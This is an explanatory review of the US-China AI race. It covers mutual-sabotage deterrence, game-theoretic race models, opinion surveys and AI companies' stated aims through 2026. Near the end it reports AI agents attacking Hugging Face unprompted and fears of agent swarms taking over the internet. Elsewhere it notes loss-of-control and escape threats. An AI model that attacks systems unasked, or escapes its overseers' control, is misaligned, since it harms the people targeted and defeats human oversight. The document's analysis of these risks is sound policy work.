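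"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that each power make clear it would disable any project about to give a rival dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would spy on foreign laboratories, and one that discovered a bid for superintelligence could secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb it. Because every government would expect this, none would try for a monopoly, and all could continue developing less dangerous AI. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, it recommends spelling out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. Under the proposal, the United States would still compete, making more of its own chips, and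 would keep the technology from terrorists.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A country under nuclear attack can detect the missiles and still retaliate after they land. Sabotage has to come before the rival gains its advantage, when there is much less to detect. AI systems might begin to improve themselves inside a data centre without any change visible from outside. A government could be too late if it waited for proof, but acting on suspicion might mean attacking ordinary research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the scheme would need to deter anyone, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

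An attack might also only delay the other side's work. Copies of a model's weights could survive elsewhere, and a government that expected sabotage would protect and scatter its data centres. If cyberattacks failed, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and bombing a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless activity. They think a government might still take the risk if the other side's AI was clearly improving itself at great speed, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of force is therefore least believable early on, when there is still time to negotiate, and becomes more believable as both governments grow more afraid.

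Hidden sabotage could well slow a project down, but it is a much weaker permanent guarantee than nuclear deterrence because it has to succeed again each time a rival rebuilds.

### If one of the premises is false

The first premise to be tested will be the date. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare, a legal site, that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But they also report that estimates of the time remaining have since fallen quickly, and that AI already does much of the programming behind new AI. If superintelligence is decades away, a crash programme would waste money and needlessly alarm China, though ordinary competition over chips and research would still make sense. The argument in *The Manhattan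 Trap* about what happens if superintelligence becomes possible would still be valid, and governments would have longer to develop inspections.

Without a decisive strategic advantage, the proposal loses its main purpose. With no permanent victory to win or prevent, states would have little reason for sabotage or preventive war. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's critique would also lose much of its force, since it relies on the same premise, but it would no longer be needed because there would be no race to argue against. Loss of control would still be dangerous, because a system can do enormous harm without defeating an army. A government that wrongly feared for its nuclear deterrent might also fire first in a crisis.

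If a Chinese victory would be no worse for the world than an American one, the United States might still race out of self-interest, as might any state that did not want to depend on a foreign power. But Aschenbrenner could no longer say that the United States was protecting freedom everywhere, and other democracies would have less reason to help. Katzke and Futerman agree with him that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, provided the United States remained a democracy, but they question whether it would.

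Verification matters to all three strategies. If governments can detect a superintelligence project from outside, they can check compliance with a treaty, but they can also find targets to attack. If they can't, Aschenbrenner is right to distrust a treaty, but the threat of sabotage also fails, and a rival is less likely to launch a preventive war against a project it has not noticed. His opponents therefore cannot consistently assume that China would detect an American project early enough to attack it, but that detection would be impossible under a treaty. Katzke and Futerman are consistent, since they expect detection in both cases.

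Good detection would only partly answer Aschenbrenner's objection, because he is worried about speed. If a country that cheated could win within three months, inspectors who took four months to find its project would be too late. An agreement would have to stop countries well short of superintelligence, so that inspectors had time to catch a cheat before it got there.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States publish methods of controlling AI, a step that needs no inspectors. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A government might still withhold any safety research that also made models more capable.

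The claim that a lead buys time for safety has the least support at present. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years and wrote that two months would leave no margin. Asia Society estimated the American lead in 2026 at two to three months. By his own standard, racing would not currently make the United States safer unless it first greatly widened the lead. He would reply that this is why the laboratories need protection from spies. But the government would also have to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. This is slightly too harsh, because the administration's 2025 plan supported research into controlling AI, though it did not promise to delay anything. If a lead would not buy time for safety, fear of a Chinese victory is still a reason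 to race, but concern about loss of control becomes a reason not to.

The argument also assumes that a race already exists. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American Manhattan Project could create the competitor it was supposed to defeat. The United States might then lose, which Rendall and colleagues count as a separate danger of racing. Their evidence is mostly public behaviour, though, and a secret Chinese programme would be hard to rule out.

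### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order describes the United States as being in a race for technological dominance in AI and compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Energy Department in charge. The department's laboratories include Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs.

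The department's task is much narrower than the one Aschenbrenner described. It must connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single system, train AI models on them and use those models to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order gave the department 270 days to show that the system could work on at least one scientific problem. It did not make AGI or superintelligence a goal. The leading AI companies could join as partners, but they kept their own models, staff and commercial plans. The order provided no money, so the work depended on what Congress appropriated.

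In these respects the mission is closer to a large research programme than to either proposal for a Manhattan Project. Like those proposals, though, it brings private AI developers together with government computers, security vetting and weapons laboratories. A later president who wanted a superintelligence project could build on those arrangements, but the government would still have to find much more money and persuade or compel the companies to combine their best models and researchers.

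## Models and experiments on AI races

Many arguments about AI races, including Katzke and Futerman's, depend on invented payoffs. Some researchers have therefore built models in which the choice to race follows from a few assumptions, such as how dangerous haste is and how much each side fears the other. These models can show which values an argument depends on, though not what the true values are. Other researchers have presented people with the choice to race in surveys and role-playing games.

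### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short Oxford University report that a journal published in 2016. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

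A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *L*, and the enmity *e*. The follower has two options:

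- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so the follower's average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It then succeeds with about that probability, so its average payoff is about *s* − *L*.

Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of *L*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

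Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and there is no risk. The teams' abilities don't change between the three cases and the leader always wins, but in the first two it has to cut its precautions to discourage the follower from cutting even more.

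Since only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, doubling the lead reduces the leader's risk by the same amount as halving the enmity. One could therefore cite the formula in support of either Aschenbrenner's plan to widen the American lead or the opposite plan to build trust with China. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects, but they don't compare the difficulty of doing so with that of widening the lead. In practice, lead and enmity are probably connected. If chip controls double both a country's lead and the enmity, the risk stays the same.

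### When knowing more is dangerous

In the full model, the teams' capabilities are random, and the teams may or may not know them. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated with the paper's formulas. Capability is on the same scale as before, so with a range of 0 to 2, differences in capability can easily outweigh differences in caution.

| Enmity and range of capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
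|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is always true. A team that knows neither side's capability has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Lowering that level slightly helps it win only if the teams are nearly equal, but makes every victory more dangerous. Teams that know both capabilities can see when they are nearly equal, and the leader then gives up most of its precautions.

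If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. This matters less in the upper row, where capabilities vary widely and a weak team seldom wins. In the lower row every team is weak, so sharing information about capabilities helps by letting a team with a clear lead take fewer risks.

More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a capability range of 0 to 2 and complete ignorance, two teams take no risk, while five have a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and the range is wide, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

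Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the task was. Today developers publish test results, and analysts estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI models in months. Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, the widespread belief that this gap is small is itself a source of danger. However, the model assumes that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other afterwards, and the effect of information depends heavily on that assumption.

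### How much worse than defeat a disaster must seem

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins while racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. Pausing slows a state down, but chance also affects who wins, so the slower state may still come first.

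A safe victory is worth 1. In the harshest, winner-takes-all version, a rival's safe victory is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *C* is 0, being dominated is as bad as losing control of AI. If *C* is 2, the drop in value from being dominated to catastrophe is twice the drop from victory to being dominated.

With two equal states and the paper's sharpest setting, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). These values are equal when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

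Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile for a state only at a much higher *C*, above about 8.9. It would cut the state's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 per cent but reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival would probably win and would still be careless. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma. Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

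The paper's formulas give these thresholds under other assumptions, again for equal states:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing alone is worthwhile if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the top row, but chance plays a larger part | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the top row, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

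Roussel and colleagues describe the third row as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so it measures uncertainty about who will win. This uncertainty makes racing less tempting because a state gains less by sprinting.

They also present the freedom to set *C* above 1 as an advance on the 2013 model, which they say understated how bad a loss of control could be. But in both models, payoffs affect a state's choice only through one ratio: the gap between winning and being beaten divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the 2013 model that ratio is the enmity. With *C* at 1.6 the gaps are 1 and 2.6, so the ratio is about 0.38. A state that fears catastrophe more is therefore mathematically equivalent to one with less enmity. The new results come from giving states only two options and letting chance affect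 who wins.

Those changes matter most when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both behaved alike, it would pause, even against a racing rival, once *C* exceeded about 1.4. The weaker state would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because the leader's pause raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The leader's pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to just under 6. In the 2013 model, the follower never gets this opportunity, because the leader always goes just fast enough to stay ahead.

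The value of a mutual pause also depends on the assumption that it ends with one state building superintelligence in complete safety. If nobody ever learned how to do that, the moratorium would have to last indefinitely, and governments would be comparing a race with the present balance of power. This might make a pause more attractive to a state satisfied with that balance and less attractive to one that wants to change it.

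Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of *C* are rising, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. These are evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but they do not show whether any government considers the gap between domination and catastrophe 1.6 times as large as the gap between victory and domination. The US government also loosened its rules on AI developers in 2025. A government could reject the 15 per cent figure too, since it is an assumption that the paper derives loosely from surveys of AI researchers.

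### What racing alone is worth

Another way to find the weak point in a case for racing is to grant its premises and change the payoffs one at a time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the world, and revise it in three steps. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are symmetrical.

| What happens | View of those who favour racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that AGI brings dominance | After adding the gains from cooperation |
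|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper mostly develops the first revision. It adds two dangers to those that Katzke and Futerman describe (war, loss of control and abuse of power by the winner): a chain of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines that individually do as they are told. Technical research would help mainly with loss of control. The other dangers require laws, treaties and public debate, which take time no matter how fast computers are. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

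Yet this revision leaves A's choice unchanged. A still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The revision reduces the payoff only where both sides race, although a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

The next change to the payoffs reflects doubts that the winner would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a long lead, not just the first AGI. A rival could prevent a long lead by stealing the model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels on a common scale of computer security. Racing alone is now worth no more than holding back together. But A still has nothing to lose by racing, because it gets 3 either way if B holds back and does better by racing if B races. Dung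 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense that it isn't better in every case.

A does better by holding back with B only when cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their size, so the conclusion depends only on whether sharing in a cooperative outcome is better than racing alone. As with Katzke and Futerman's table, anyone who values supremacy highly enough will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could strengthen their case by applying the risk to a lone racer as well. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that races alone carries the full 15 per cent risk, fear of catastrophe is enough to turn the game into a trust dilemma without extra gains from cooperation.

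Their argument also assumes that a country can influence its rival. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. In 2025 they saw that governments were putting little money into the most advanced models, researchers were moving freely between countries, and companies were publishing model weights. They thought all three would be unlikely in a real race, but governments can change each of them fairly quickly.

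### Rivals that can react

A company or country that sees its competitor speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response may discourage the competitor from speeding up in the first place. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, models this with two profit-seeking companies. Each company can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Once the better of their two AI systems gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. "Pacing" means that the companies advance together, no faster than safety research does.

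A company's profits grow as it advances, at a rate the economists call α, and shrink as its rival advances, at a smaller rate β. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster during a race compares with two thresholds:

- (1 − *g*)(α − β) is the extra growth in profits that each company gets if both race instead of pacing. If the risk is lower than this, pacing cannot last, because both do better in a race.
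- (1 − *g*)α is the extra growth a company gets by racing when its rival's behaviour does not change. If the risk is higher than this, an all-out race cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that races.

Between the thresholds, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. This is the trust dilemma again, but here it follows from profits and risk instead of being assumed. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience also favours pacing.

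In one example, a small difference in expected profits is enough to keep a race going. The risk is 0.9, just below the upper threshold, and one company has a small lead. If its rival races, the leader can expect profits of 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down, about 1.5 per cent less, so it races. If it expected its rival to slow down, it would prefer to slow down too.

Surprisingly, more hostility can make pacing easier in this model. If the rival's progress does more harm, β is larger and the lower threshold falls, so pacing becomes possible at a lower risk, at least where the risk is constant once the companies are ahead of safety research. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more enmity always increases the danger. The results differ because the 2013 race ends with a single winner, while these two companies keep competing for as long as they survive, so a race that hurts both isn't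 worthwhile. Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether superintelligence would end the contest. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries, but their model doesn't include permanent domination, so it fits Kahl's picture of several lasting contests better than Aschenbrenner's.

Information about a rival's progress also has the opposite effect in this model, making pacing easier to sustain. Companies often use their best models internally before announcing them, so the economists add a delay before a rival can see new progress. A company that breaks an agreement to pace can then race in secret and keep the lead it has gained by the time its rival finds out. When the risk is between the thresholds, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. The economists suggest that companies could shorten it by letting outside evaluators observe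 their unreleased models.

The two findings are compatible. In the 2013 model, a team that learns it is nearly level with a rival can respond only by cutting its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use what they learn to punish a rival that cheats, and because each knows this, neither cheats. Whether inspections would ease or intensify a race between states therefore depends on how much time remains when the inspectors report. If the report came too late for the other state to punish cheating, it would only give that state a reason to hurry.

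### Asking the American public

All these models leave out how people respond to being told there is a race. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a June 2018 YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. A computer then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or none. The nationalist article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The article on the risks of an arms race warned of catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The common-humanity article gave the same warning but quoted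 the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's good.

The participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

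On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. In the Center for the Governance of AI's report, the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, so people's views on one policy were almost unrelated to their views on the other. Of those who supported cooperation, 29 per cent also supported more military investment. Trump held a similar mix of positions in November 2026.

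Unlike the nationalist and common-humanity articles, the article about the risks of an arms race had a measurable effect. The chapter reports that reading it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but does not say on what scale, while the report's summary says that it "slightly decreases" support. People who read the article were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

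The experiment doesn't establish that warnings persuade people and appeals to humanity don't. Two of the articles contained the same warning of war but differed in both their message and whom they quoted, so Musk's name might explain part of the difference in their effects. The more serious problem is that everyone, including the people who read no article, had already been told that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore cannot measure the effect of the race frame itself, only how different messages affect people who have just heard that there is a race.

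The survey also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The average answer ranged from 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48 per cent for making AI systems share human values. Americans did not see their own country as clearly ahead. Forty-five per cent rated China's AI research above average for an industrialized country, and 36 per cent said the same of American research. Only 7 per cent called China's research the best in the world, and 10 per cent chose that answer for American research. Zhang and Dafoe, by contrast, thought the two countries led the world by almost any measure.

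Opinion may well have changed since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, cite this as a sign of broad support for a moratorium. As they report it, the poll question did not address the problem their paper is about, what the United States should do if China continues developing it. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were willing to support both cooperation and military investment, so a majority could easily favour caution while a majority also favoured keeping up with China.

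### Crisis scenarios and role play

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online post, reports a small pilot study in which 42 members of a chat group for readers of the website LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation within the next 100 years. About half of them first read a scenario that put them in a president's position. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of those who read it, 38 per cent, or about eight people, authorized the strike.

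The same readers thought cooperation was more likely than the others did. They put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with 13, and the chance of moving most research into a jointly monitored international project at 20 per cent, compared with 13. Perhaps imagining a crisis made an agreement seem more necessary. If so, vivid talk of an AI conflict would not always push people towards racing. But the estimates measured how likely readers thought cooperation was, not whether they wanted it. And with about twenty people in each group, all from a community that already discusses AI risk, the result does little more than justify a proper experiment.

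In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. They choose what to research and whom to deal with, and live with the results over several rounds. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races destabilized the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly negotiated agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

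The game's designers decided how dangerous fast development would be, so the finding that races end badly partly reflects the rules. The players' choices are more informative. They often sought agreements even though the setting encouraged competition, which suggests that many saw their situation as closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma. Still, the evidence is limited to what the organizers noticed, and no comparison group played under different rules or heard a different introduction.

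### From participants to presidents

Heads of government differ from the people in these studies in ways that could push their decisions in either direction. They get secret intelligence and can question their advisers for weeks, so they may be less easily swayed by a news article or a one-page scenario. They also have to live with the consequences of their decisions, whereas someone who authorizes a strike in an online survey risks nothing, and a player who breaks a treaty has usually finished the game by that evening. Leaders have often fought their way to office, and people who do that may care more about winning than a random sample does.

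Researchers also cannot randomly assign presidents to hear different messages. Two leaders' decisions matter most here, and the average response of 2,000 members of the public may not describe either of them. Surveys of voters are more useful for judging what the public would let a leader do. That applies more to Washington than to Beijing, and Zhang and Dafoe surveyed only Americans, although they hoped to survey people in China later.

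A related weakness of most of the models is that they treat a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party in power is also playing a game against the other party, with a presidential election every four years, and may prefer a policy that works by the next election over one that serves the country longer. A president could correctly see that the country was in a trust dilemma and still race because an opponent would call restraint weakness. The pressures in China are different, and outsiders know less about them.

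Leaders' public statements are poor evidence of which payoffs they believe in, because leaders also use them to bargain. A president who privately feared losing control of AI might still talk about winning to get better terms. Historians learned what American officials had thought about the Baruch Plan from papers the government opened long afterwards. Nobody outside the two governments can yet read the equivalent papers for Trump and Xi.

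## What AI companies have said they are building for

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to make money for investors. They named no country as a rival, but they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Much of what AI companies have since said about their purpose rests on the same idea that the right people must lead AI development.

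### A promise to help a competitor

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

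Such a promise could slow a race, because a careful competitor would no longer need to hurry to beat OpenAI. Its wording did not limit it to American projects. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a competitor shared its values. The promise also covered only a project that got close "before we do". Two companies that were level would be under the most pressure to cut corners, yet they could race to the end without triggering it. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the forefront of AI, on the grounds that advocating safety would not be enough.

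OpenAI treated the clause as important for some years. In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it described the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives right.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles, none of which requires OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. He expected periods when the company would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is broader than the old clause because it includes governments and allows for waiting, but Altman didn't specify what would trigger it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the promise to step aside had gone. Altman didn't mention its removal, although he promised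 to be open about changes of principle.

OpenAI still had the 2018 charter on its website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work. The company has not openly withdrawn the clause, but it no longer presents it as a working commitment. Its formal mission statement has also become shorter. *OpenAI Quietly Removes "Safely" From Its Mission* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports that the earlier version promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a financial return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by 2024 only a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity remained.

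### Democracies in the lead

Appeals to national rivalry predate OpenAI's charter. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Altman made a similar case in The Washington Post in July 2024, when he called for an American-led coalition to keep AI in democratic hands. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, quotes his warning that if China took the lead, it would force the sharing of user data, spy more on its own citizens and develop new cyberweapons. Altman wanted heavy public and private investment in data centres and continued talks with China, and he suggested the IAEA and ICANN as possible models for a world body. Werner objects that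 Altman's "we" refers to both his company and his country, as though their interests were the same.

Three months later Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found its competitor Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping chips from its rivals. It would then use military superiority as a threat and AI's economic benefits as an incentive. As Transformer describes it, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share the benefits, or face a stronger army.

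The proposal combines a shared project with a race for dominance, since many countries would share the benefits, but only after one side has won. It also has the same sequencing problem as the 1946 talks. A country that accepted would have to stop competing while the coalition kept its weapons, and it could do little if the promised benefits never came.

In early 2025 Amodei argued, as quoted by 404 Media, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. He also told ChinaTalk that a common objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, was "absolutely correct". He saw building a lead first as the only way to have safety laws without falling behind.

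In a March 2025 submission to the US government on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI said it hoped to ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, including at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Fewer copyright restrictions would have saved OpenAI money and lawsuits regardless of any rivalry with China.

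### What companies wanted from Washington

Transformer's investigation describes how companies cited the race with China to seek contracts and resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

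Companies also disagreed about how to respond to the AI race. Anthropic wanted strict chip controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each policy suited the company that proposed it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them, but this doesn't show that either company was insincere. Werner thinks the race rhetoric is dangerous, but still finds a deep conviction that AI is winner-takes-all in Altman's and Amodei's early writings.

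People also moved between government and industry. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and was one of several officials behind the chip controls. In December 2025, speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead.

The investigation is based on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, an established critic of the race story. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy. But most of the investigation's evidence is public statements and spending that anyone can check.

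Officials and industry groups argue that the race is justified. David Sacks said the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek proved that the contest was close and justified repealing Biden's order on AI. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The head of the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, said that American politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. DeepSeek's results did show that Chinese developers were close behind, as Sacks argued, but they did not show that safety rules would decide who came first.

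### "Pacing the Frontier"

By mid-2026, some AI companies were asking for help to slow down. In June, two senior people at Anthropic proposed a way for developers to coordinate a pause, provided each could verify that its rivals had stopped. They wanted to prevent anyone from using the pause "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it called for tools that would let the world control the speed of development, especially if AI systems began to design their successors faster than people could follow. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. According to the AI blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some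 point need to slow the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described two obstacles to slowing down: roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and American companies feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI progress to slow immediately. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might deceive people or escape control, but he argued that an extra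 year or two of research now could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts lasting access to its offices, systems and unreleased models, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
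3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would negotiate with China, starting with a ban on AI help for biological weapons. Later stages would be safety tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and possibly a full pause.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests the first step is useful, because a company has less to gain from racing in secret if outsiders can see its unreleased work. OpenAI promised to take the same step, and the White House accord later that month also called for outside auditors. The other steps are harder to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that Amodei cited the American-Soviet missile limits as a model for the speed limit, but satellites could count missiles, and nobody can see from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor.

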